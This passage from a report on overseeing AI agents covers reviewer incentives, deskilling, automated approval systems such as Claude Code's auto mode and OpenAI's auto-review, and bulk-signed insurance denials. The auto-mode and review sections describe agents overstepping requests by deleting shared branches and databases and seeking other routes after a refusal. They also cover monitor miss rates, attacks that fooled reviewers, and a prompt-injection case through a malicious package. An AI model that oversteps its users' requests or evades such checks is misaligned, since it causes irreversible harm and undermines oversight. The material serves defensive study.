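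### Making the check cheaper

In Wharton's account, Cachon says that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. In the payment model, if better tools halve the cost of effort, the company needs to pay only half as much per correct output to get the same effort from the reviewer. If the company leaves the seeding bonus unchanged, effort doubles from 0.5 to 1 and the reviewer catches every error. Real reviewers won't become perfect, but they are more likely to open a source if a link leads to the right paragraph than if they have to search a 60-page document for it.

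Researchers have tested this approach on agents more than most others, with mixed results. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the linked checklist didn't help people catch more wrong answers. In the DeepFact study, an AI's verdicts and evidence made specialists much more accurate. An important difference is that the checklist was based on the agent's own account, whereas the specialists received evidence gathered for checking.

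The most useful review aids bring in something the agent didn't write. A link to an original source lets the reviewer check the agent's claim against what someone else wrote. A test that a person wrote from the requirements also gives the reviewer something independent to check against. A diff shows everything that changed, including changes the agent left out of its summary. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs also tended to review risky actions more closely, though this may be because careful developers do both.

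The AI can also be easier to check if its weaknesses are predictable. Bastani and Cachon recommend systems that are reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others over systems that are fairly good at everything, because reviewers can then concentrate on the weak spots.

### A routine for one person

Someone who works alone has no employer to pay bonuses and no colleague to take over. Imagine a freelance bookkeeper whose agent prepares monthly tax returns for 20 clients. The bookkeeper could spend 15 minutes on each return:

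| Step | Time | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening the return, write down roughly how much tax the client should owe | 2 minutes | Experiments with single AI suggestions, not agents |
| Trace the three largest figures to bank statements or invoices | 6 minutes | Tests of evidence given to people checking agents' reports |
| Read a list of everything that changed since last month | 3 minutes | A survey link between reading diffs and closer review |
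| Name the entry most likely to be wrong and look it up | 3 minutes | Searches for simple targets, with mixed results |
| Tell the client which figures were checked | 1 minute | Reasoning about incentives, with no direct test |

If the first estimate and the agent's figure differ widely, the bookkeeper should recheck the documents before changing anything, because either could be wrong. If they agree, the bookkeeper should still trace the three figures.

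At this pace, the bookkeeper can review four returns an hour and all 20 in five hours, but doing them all in one evening would be a mistake. Reviewing four at a sitting, with no other work open, fits the evidence that people miss more when they hurry or have something else to do, although nobody has established that four is the right number.

The bookkeeper could also have a small program put one of the agent's old mistakes into a copy of one return each month, then reveal it after the review and restore the original. That would seed 5% of the returns. There would be no bonus, and the research on seeds comes from airports and laboratories rather than people working alone. Still, a missed seed would at least be a warning that the reviews had become careless.

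In a busy month, the bookkeeper will be tempted to skip most of this, and the returns will look the same if they do. The note to the client is the only part that someone else would notice was missing.

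## Keeping the skill that checking depends on

A bookkeeper can estimate how much tax a client should owe only because they have prepared hundreds of returns by hand. If an agent prepares every return for the next three years, those estimates may get worse, even if the bookkeeper reviews each one carefully. A trainee who starts out with an agent may never learn to estimate tax this way. And a bookkeeper who still knows tax well may not know that a client sold a van in March.

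People often call all of this deskilling, which means losing a skill by no longer practising it once a machine does the task. Strictly, the word fits only the experienced bookkeeper. The trainee never had the skill, and the person who missed the van has lost track of one client's affairs rather than lost a skill. Bainbridge warned about lost practice in 1983, but researchers have only recently begun to measure it in people who use AI.

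### Experts who stop practising

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), examined how well doctors did without the software once they had started using it. The 19 doctors, at four Polish centres, had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without it in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

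This design can't show that the AI, rather than something else that changed at the same time, caused the drop, because no comparison group of doctors went without the software throughout. Zhou notes that the patients differed somewhat and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Venet Osmani, quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 28 years. The doctors may instead have searched less actively because they had got used to the software pointing things out.

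A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they used the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The trial can't rule out a real loss, since its 95% interval includes a fall to about 23%. The AI hadn't improved the experienced doctors' detection, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients at the time.

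They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held up. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) rates the Polish result as an early signal rather than a demonstrated effect, which seems right.

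*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor of how well they flew an approach by hand than total flying experience. In other research it cites, pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, and reviewing an agent's work draws mostly on thinking skills.

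### Beginners who never do the work

The evidence on learning is stronger because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the complete code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster.

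The gap between developers who used AI and those who didn't was largest on questions about finding and explaining faults, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. It was smallest on questions about what a piece of code does, perhaps because both groups had read plenty of code. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

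Some people learned well with AI. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while four who had the AI write everything averaged 39%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more motivated to learn. The experiment also lasted only about an hour. The developers were new to Trio but not to programming, and more than half had at least seven years' experience.

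Other trials have had mixed results on whether AI harms learning, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several of them. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,000 high-school students either no AI, an ordinary GPT-4 tutor or a version that offered hints instead of answers. The ordinary tutor raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without AI, by 17%. The hint version raised practice scores even more, with no detectable loss on the exam.

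Contractor and Reyes (2026) found in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that students who studied with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it. This gain was about a quarter of what a study session achieved by itself, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Fan reports that the students who gained most had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they had to work without it.

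Studies in which people choose whether to use AI are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't, but those who asked may have been weaker to begin with. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and linked signs of AI-reliant practice to slower improvement, but not among those who had reached elite contests.

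| Study | Who decided on AI use | Performance without AI | Can it show cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Researchers, at random | Worse | Yes, for a quiz straight afterwards |
| Bastani and colleagues | Researchers, at random | Worse after answers, no detectable loss after hints | Yes, for one later exam |
| Contractor and Reyes | Researchers, at random | Better | Yes, up to a week later |
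| *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* | Participants | Worse | No, not from this comparison |
| Yao | Programmers | Slower improvement for some | No |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Clinics, with a before-and-after comparison | Worse | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Researchers, in the same order for every doctor | No detectable change | Only weakly, without a comparison group |

The randomised trials therefore show that AI can impair learning but doesn't have to. None of them followed beginners for the years it takes to become an expert. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) come closer to following a real career in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They report that doctors who trained with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it, but they studied only six doctors and relied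 on existing records.

### Losing track of one's own project

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. One engineer explained that people who track down a hard fault by hand learn how the system works by reading documents and code that turn out to be unrelated to the fault. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer gets the fix but doesn't gain that understanding of the system.

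An engineer in this position may be as good a programmer as ever. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a check that looks redundant but is there because one old customer sends payments in an unusual format. A reviewer who wrote the payment system would probably remember the customer, while an equally skilled reviewer who had only approved the agent's changes might not. Practice exercises wouldn't help, because the missing knowledge is about this system. The reviewer would have to spend time on the project itself, for example by fixing an occasional fault by hand or explaining to a colleague how part of it works.

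People have long reviewed code they didn't write, but on a human team a reviewer can usually ask someone who understands that part of the project. If an agent wrote most of the code, there may be no such person.

Anthropic calls the wider problem a "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that people may lose by using it. One employee worried less about being unable to write code than about being unable to use AI safely. Some employees weren't worried, including one who admitted to losing skills but said, "I just don't need them anymore!" Others occasionally do a task without AI to stay sharp.

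These interviews show what some engineers have noticed, but not how many have lost track of their projects or how many more errors they miss as a result. The survey wasn't anonymous, the people who replied may have had stronger views than those who didn't, and they were using models from mid-2025. Nobody seems to have measured this loss directly. Researchers could measure it by asking people to find faults in their own project and in an unfamiliar one, then comparing teams that wrote their code with teams that delegated it.

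### A reserve of people who can check unaided

Gan and Gan propose that organisations keep a reserve of people who can find errors without their usual automated checker. The proposal aims to preserve this ability and doesn't try to choose which jobs to keep. An organisation would first name an error it must catch, then work out what evidence people would still have if the checker failed, and whether their skill would last until the checker was working again or help arrived. People could keep the skill through simulations or exercises instead of routine work, if tests showed this was enough.

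Skill in this model is a person's ability to tell faulty work from sound work, which psychologists measure as

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound work has a d′ of 1.645. When a person and a checker contribute independent evidence, their squared d′ values add up.

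Gan and Gan used this rule to simulate organisations that each choose how much practice to pay for. The organisations bear all the harm from their own errors, so none of them is skimping on practice while others suffer the results.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
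| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People's skill hardly matters while the strongest checker is working. If an organisation with that checker kept as much skill as the one with the middle checker, it would catch about 99.6% of errors instead of 99.3%. When the checker failed, it would catch 50% instead of 21.5%. An organisation that expects few failures may reasonably decide not to maintain the extra skill.

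Retraining people after the checker fails is not a reliable fallback. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, they need to start with about 1.37 times the required skill (1/0.9³).

The cost of keeping a reserve of skill looks modest in the simulation. Requiring every organisation to be able to catch at least half of the errors without its checker adds nothing to total costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the strongest, which still has the lowest total cost. These costs combine practice, training and the harm from errors, and the model's numbers are illustrative, so they don't measure how much output a real team would give up.

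A rule for nuclear reactor operators gives a rough idea of how much output a reviewer would lose by regularly working without AI. Gan and Gan report that US operators keep an active licence only if they work at least seven eight-hour shifts, or five 12-hour ones, each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Seven eight-hour shifts total 56 hours, or about 11% of the quarter for a reviewer with a 40-hour week. If agents normally make the reviewer four times as productive, working those hours without AI would reduce output by 0.11 × (1 − 1/4), or about 8%. The loss cannot exceed 11%, however productive agents make the reviewer.

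An organisation could also accept more false alarms during a failure. In the simulation, people with the weakest skills catch 21.5% of errors if they may wrongly flag 5% of sound work, and 50.6% if they may wrongly flag 20%. This needs no extra practice, but somebody has to deal with all the sound work they flag.

For organisations that do want to choose which roles to keep, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, offer a procedure from the research lab of the bank Santander. After a check that automation would bring a net benefit of at least 15%, it scores each role from 0 to 1 on four risks. A score of 0.70 or more for lost know-how or lost resilience means keeping the human role. The know-how score is

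0.4 × (1 − how far people can write the knowledge down) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality.

The lab's researchers chose these weights by consensus. Under them, a role whose knowledge people can write down completely can't score above 0.6, so the know-how test would never protect it from automation, even if nobody could rebuild the team. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues score an example senior role at 0.56, low enough to automate if it passes the other tests. They also assume that this risk grows by 0.03 a year, which would bring the same role to 0.71 after five years, when the people who held it may have left.

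### Whether people will simply adapt

Few people can do long division quickly any more, and hardly anyone minds, because calculators are reliable. People who use search engines remember fewer facts but have had to learn which websites to trust. Several of Anthropic's engineers made a similar argument about programming, which has moved away from the details of the machine before. One rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that coding will go back to how it used to be.

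The calculator is a poor comparison as long as organisations ask people to catch the agent's errors, because nobody employs a person to check a calculator's sums. Fan adds that when earlier technologies took over simpler mental work, schools responded by teaching harder work, whereas students now hand much of the harder work to AI as well. Another engineer's reply, that lost skills would come back if needed, is more convincing for experts than for beginners, who have no earlier skill to recover. In the simulation by Gan and Gan, ten periods of rebuilding close most of the gap.

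Reviewing might also become a skill that people learn separately, as editors learn to find faults in books they couldn't have written. A trainee could search an agent's past work for hundreds of known mistakes, more than most people meet while doing the work themselves, and learn immediately which ones they had missed. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. But approving an agent's work all day doesn't train reviewers in this way, because they rarely find out what they missed. Engineers may not even be getting more practice at reading code. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026) found that engineers reported reviewing other developers' code less when they worked with AI.

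A long randomised trial could settle much of this. Gan and Gan suggest introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and repeatedly testing how many errors people catch without it. Some teams, also chosen at random, would receive training to replace the lost practice. If people with the tool did as well on these tests as those still waiting for it, the worry that experts lose their skill would look exaggerated. If they got worse but training prevented it, organisations would know to pay for the training. The tests would need more than 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, which are too few to detect the loss that the simulation predicts over a single period.

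A trial would compare beginners who learn by doing the work with beginners who learn only by reviewing work with planted faults and getting feedback. A year or two later, both groups would look for unfamiliar errors in an agent's work, with and without their usual AI tools. The test with tools is needed because people who expect reviewers to adapt could fairly object that nobody will work unaided. It should include errors that the tools miss. If the review-only group found as many of those errors as the other group, beginners wouldn't need to do the work by hand to learn to check it.

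## Handing checks to machines and saving people for fewer decisions

Even a skilled, rested reviewer can't think carefully about every step an agent takes. The main response in 2026 has been to have software approve routine actions and send people only those that are irreversible, costly or uncertain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, have all released a version of this for programmers.

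People could have very few decisions left to make. Anthropic had a model classify almost a million actions that agents took through its service for developers, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes forty actions per session would take an irreversible one about once every three sessions. Many of these would be harmless, such as Anthropic's example of an email to a customer.

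### Sorting actions by what they could cost

In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, who runs security at the financial technology company Infineo, sorts actions by "what can be unwound versus what can't." *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, reserves human decisions for actions that could change valuable live data, move money or send sensitive information outside the company. The table applies these ideas to a coding agent and an agent that files expenses.

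| Possible harm | Coding agent | Expense agent | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | Read a file, edit code in the project | Read a receipt, fill in a draft claim | The agent |
| Depends on the circumstances | Run a script, delete a branch (a separate line of work on the code) | Open a shared folder, message a colleague | Software, which can involve a person |
| Large or hard to undo | Release code to customers, change live data | Submit a claim for payment, change a bank account number | A person |
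| Never acceptable | Send passwords to an outside website | Publish colleagues' bank details | A fixed rule that blocks it |

A prompt is worth showing if the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes to answer. Suppose a careful answer takes one minute and the person refuses 60% of harmful requests, about the share in Yan's study. If a harmful edit takes ten minutes to undo, the prompt is worth showing only when at least one request in six is harmful. If a harmful deletion takes 6,000 minutes to put right, the threshold falls to one in 3,600.

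The same command can carry different risks in different situations. Sending code to a company's private store is routine, but sending it to a public one may be a leak, so Anthropic's software checks which kind it is. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's software can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it, because the command alone doesn't show what the script does.

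Actions that are cheap individually can also be expensive in bulk. Garcia recalls students who found they could order 18,000 cups of water from a fast-food chain's AI because water was free. A rule applied to each cup separately would have allowed the whole order, so an organisation also needs limits on totals.

Organisations can move an action to a safer row by making it easier to undo. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems in a setup that reverses any command they block and tells the agent why. Reversal works for files, but no software can recall a payment that has left the bank or take back a password that a stranger has seen.

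### How auto mode judges an action

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example of handing checks to a machine. Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because programmers can restore earlier versions. A separate model judges most other actions before they happen. Auto mode also suspends users' blanket permissions, such as permission to run any Python script, so that the model checks those commands too.

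The judging model first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step. More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or interfering with other people's work. The model also checks whether the user asked for the action. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent set out to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

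When auto mode blocks an action, it usually gives the agent the reason and lets it look for a safer way. It asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At the error rates Anthropic measured in March 2026, auto mode would block about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones, and let the other two dangerous ones run without a person's approval. If every block went to a person, about one request in six would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 if the person had to review every action. That should make the dangerous ones easier to notice, but most interruptions would still be false alarms.

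Agents seem to respond better to a refusal when they are told the reason for it. Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security, quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, describes agents that are asked to upgrade a database and fixate on deleting and recreating it. If Amazon only refuses permission, the agent looks for another way to delete the database. Brandwine reports much better results when Amazon explains that the deletion would disrupt a live system.

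*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI. In an example from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions took place in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what the agent can damage. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The working agent found a safer alternative for four of those, so only three interrupted a person, compared with 720 under manual approval. At Cursor, the check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption.

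These figures measure how much time users save but not how safe they are, since software that approved everything would also interrupt nobody. To measure safety, developers need to test the reviewer on actions they know to be dangerous. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of a set of artificial overreaching actions. But testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

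### How often auto mode is wrong

Apart from the study of 1,053 paid testers, the table lists the results Anthropic published in March and August 2026 that relate most directly to auto mode's error rates.

| What was tested | Result | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions | Anthropic |
| 52 real actions that overstepped what an employee had asked for | Auto mode missed 17% | Anthropic |
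| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Auto mode missed 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Artificial attacks, before and after Anthropic strengthened auto mode | Misses fell from 12% to 7% | Apollo Research tested, Anthropic reported |
| Real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged | Serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions | Anthropic, using a model as the judge |

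The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday use because the actions came from real work, but with only 52 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer false alarms.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judging model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes without meaning that it may overwrite the code's shared history. The user could easily settle this, even without understanding the command, because they know what they meant. But the software doesn't send them the question, because it has classified the action as already authorised. Sending people the uncertain cases therefore works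 only if the software can detect which cases are uncertain.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks to find weaknesses in auto mode and shared some of them with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the system, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode now caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had initially missed 12% of the unseen attacks, its miss rate on them would have fallen to about 8%. The published 7% also covers the attacks Anthropic had seen. Neither figure measures how often auto mode misses ordinary mistakes, because Apollo designed the attacks to defeat it.

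The comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret because nobody assigned users to auto mode at random. Those in auto mode may have been more experienced than other users or worked on less sensitive systems. Anthropic took flagged sessions from May and June 2026, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

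The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manually approved sessions and 250 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, and six of the flagged sessions in each group were serious. The harm rates among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%, close to Anthropic's figures, even though both ways of working would be equally dangerous. Anthropic's article doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

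Together, the tests make a good case that auto mode is better than no checks at all, and a reasonable case that it is better than the way most people answer prompts. They don't show that it is better than a careful person. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so users now have to remember to review these changes without a prompt for each command.

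Willison (2026) describes an attack that perhaps no such check can catch. A malicious software package contains instructions for the agent to download some files before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary preparation, but the program that downloads the files steals the user's data. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. AWS similarly recommends fixed limits outside the agent, because persuasion doesn't work on them. With those limits in place, an approval system can make mistakes without putting everything at risk.

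### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

Companies also use AI to review finished work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI code reviewer that OpenAI runs on every proposed change to its own software. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead the author to alter the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people.

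OpenAI deliberately made the reviewer miss some faults, because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Suppose a developer needs five minutes to assess a comment, a false alarm wastes another ten, and a real fault caught early saves 60. If p is the chance that the comment is right, its expected benefit is

60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) minutes.

The comment is worth making only if p, the probability that the fault is real, is above about 21%. A reviewer that follows this rule won't report a fault if it estimates p at 15%, even though about one in seven such faults will be real. A review can therefore be clean even when the reviewer found possible faults. Trębacz and colleagues worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

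The reviewer and the coding agent use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. When OpenAI tested the reviewer on known faults, it found more of them in code written by people than in code written by the agent. Giving the reviewer less computing power also reduced its performance more on the agent's code. Shared blind spots could explain these results, but so could subtler faults in the agent's code. The test also covered only faults that people had already confirmed, so it can't reveal any that both people and the model miss. Trębacz and colleagues judge the reviewer to be similarly effective on both kinds of code in everyday use.

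Adding reviewers helps less when they miss the same errors. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 200 of 1,000 errors. If three copies of it missed errors independently, only eight would get past all of them. But suppose the model can't detect 100 of the errors, and each copy misses a random ninth of the other 900. One copy still misses 200, but about 101 now get past all three, and a fourth copy would catch only one more. A different kind of check that caught just half of all errors, including half of those the model can't detect, would be a much worse reviewer on its own, but it would catch about 50 more.

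Using a different model is one way to get such a check. Garcia's team at Infineo has one agent write code, another audit it and a third, built on a different model, look for security holes. The third agent isn't told that an AI wrote the code. But companies train their models on similar material, so different models may share some weaknesses. A check that uses other evidence, such as a test or an original document, is likely to be more independent.

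Showing a reviewer less can also make it more independent. Auto mode's judging model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands, so the agent can't persuade it that an action is safe. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the model became worse at recognising overreaching actions. When Anthropic gave it only the agent's commands, it missed the fewest overreaching actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. But without the results, the model can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made the name up.

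### An AI reviewer with the wrong expectations

An AI reviewer with access to good evidence can still miss errors if it doesn't check that evidence. Lijo tested this in October 2026 with short financial briefs, each giving nine figures about three companies. One Claude model drafted the briefs, Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them, and a stronger Claude model reviewed them. The reviewer could check every figure with nine lookups in the companies' official accounts. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and an error that reached the client as ten hours. By that count, checking a whole brief took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

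In the main comparison, 12 of 40 draft briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate of 30%, it caught all 12. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. Wrong figures got through in nine briefs, or 22.5%. Based on the times given in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later work.

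Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Its decision to skip the check followed from its instructions, since 3% is below the break-even rate of 4.5%. A company could cause the same failure without noticing if it tells its AI reviewer how accurate the agent is, perhaps using a vendor's figure.

Warning the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. When Lijo added this warning, wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of the briefs. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but then looked up nothing. Lijo cites other work on AI code review in which removing misleading information restored the reviewer's performance, but warning about it did not. A company could also use ordinary software to require a set number of lookups instead of letting the reviewer decide how many to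 do.

Lijo tested one reviewer model on planted errors in one kind of document, and the explicit prices may have encouraged it to check all or nothing. A typical reviewer isn't given prices and may respond less sharply to a false error rate. But the experiment does show that using a machine doesn't eliminate over-trust, even though the machine never gets tired.

AI review can also be poor value. In another part of the experiment, Lijo compared briefs that the weaker model drafted and the stronger one reviewed with briefs that the stronger model wrote alone. Neither approach let an error through on 20 sets of accounts, but drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much and took about three times as long.

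### Whether people should still approve single actions

Amazon's security engineers no longer want to rely on people to approve everything an agent does. Brandwine compares the approvers to nurses who miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms. He calls Amazon's alternative "accountability end to end," The Next Web reports. Each agent has its own identity and limited permissions, the logs record whom it acted for, and the person who deployed it is responsible for the result.

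This gives people a reason to set agents up carefully, but it can't undo a leak. It may also be unfair. AWS objects that constant approval requests shift liability to people "placed in a position to fail." Someone who must answer for a script they never saw may be in a similar position.

AWS proposes reducing human review of agents one kind of task at a time. An organisation would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened next. If the record stayed good, the person would move from approving actions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, and perhaps later stop reviewing that kind of task. But a tired person who approves everything will also produce a record of near-perfect agreement, so the organisation would have to rely mainly on outcomes, which may take months to appear.

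Amazon still supports human review of finished work. AWS advises customers to have a person approve code before it reaches live systems. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents, although Amazon said that only one of them directly involved AI tools. Reviewing finished work is consistent with Brandwine's position, because the reviewer can judge the change as a whole.

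Others expect better-aligned models, which more reliably do what their users want, to reduce the need for approval. Trębacz and colleagues want agents that organisations can trust with the same permissions as employees, though they write that "we do not live in that future today." Some evidence for this hope comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, which examined whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could turn agents against their users. The attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with no approval checks. They succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its automated reviewer switched on, and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. In this test, the model's resistance to attack mattered more than the check. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and OpenAI had updated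 its reviewer by the time Anthropic published it.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that alignment will make oversight unnecessary, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. Auto mode's misses support them, since an agent that is trying to help can still misunderstand what "clean up" includes. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 *Incident Report* describes a test in which a human reviewer stopped an AI agent's harmful contribution to a public software project.

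Mitchell and colleagues want to redesign approval around what people can do well. They agree with much of what Anthropic and Amazon propose, including automatic checks, clear limits on what an agent may do alone, and reviews of whole batches of work. But they want people to stay familiar enough with the work to step in. Someone who hears from an agent three times in 10,000 actions may have little idea what it has been doing. For important decisions, they suggest that the agent offer several options instead of one to accept or reject, or that the product display the question "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They haven't tested these design proposals on people supervising agents.

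All these positions leave routine actions largely to software and important decisions to people, at least for now. They differ over whether people will make those decisions well once software handles the rest. Supporters of automatic approval expect people to use the attention they save on plans and finished work. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't report whether they do, but says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't. These customers may already have been more productive. If auto mode caused the difference, at least some of the time it saved went into producing more code, which somebody still has to review.

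## Finding out whether oversight is real

When software handles routine actions, an organisation depends more on the few decisions it leaves to people. A manager, auditor or regulator who wants to know whether those people review anything usually starts with the record of approvals, which shows only that someone clicked or signed. At Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, doctors signed hundreds of thousands of decisions in two months.

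### Denials signed in bulk

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx. A program compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it, and flagged mismatches. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

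According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Someone who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had less than ten seconds per claim. An auditor could therefore have found the problem from the totals, without timing anyone.

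Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. It estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so appeals are a poor way to find mistakes. Suppose 10% of 300,000 denials were wrong, and 5% of the affected patients appealed and won. Cigna would reverse 1,500 denials, or 0.5% of the total, and 28,500 wrong denials would stand.

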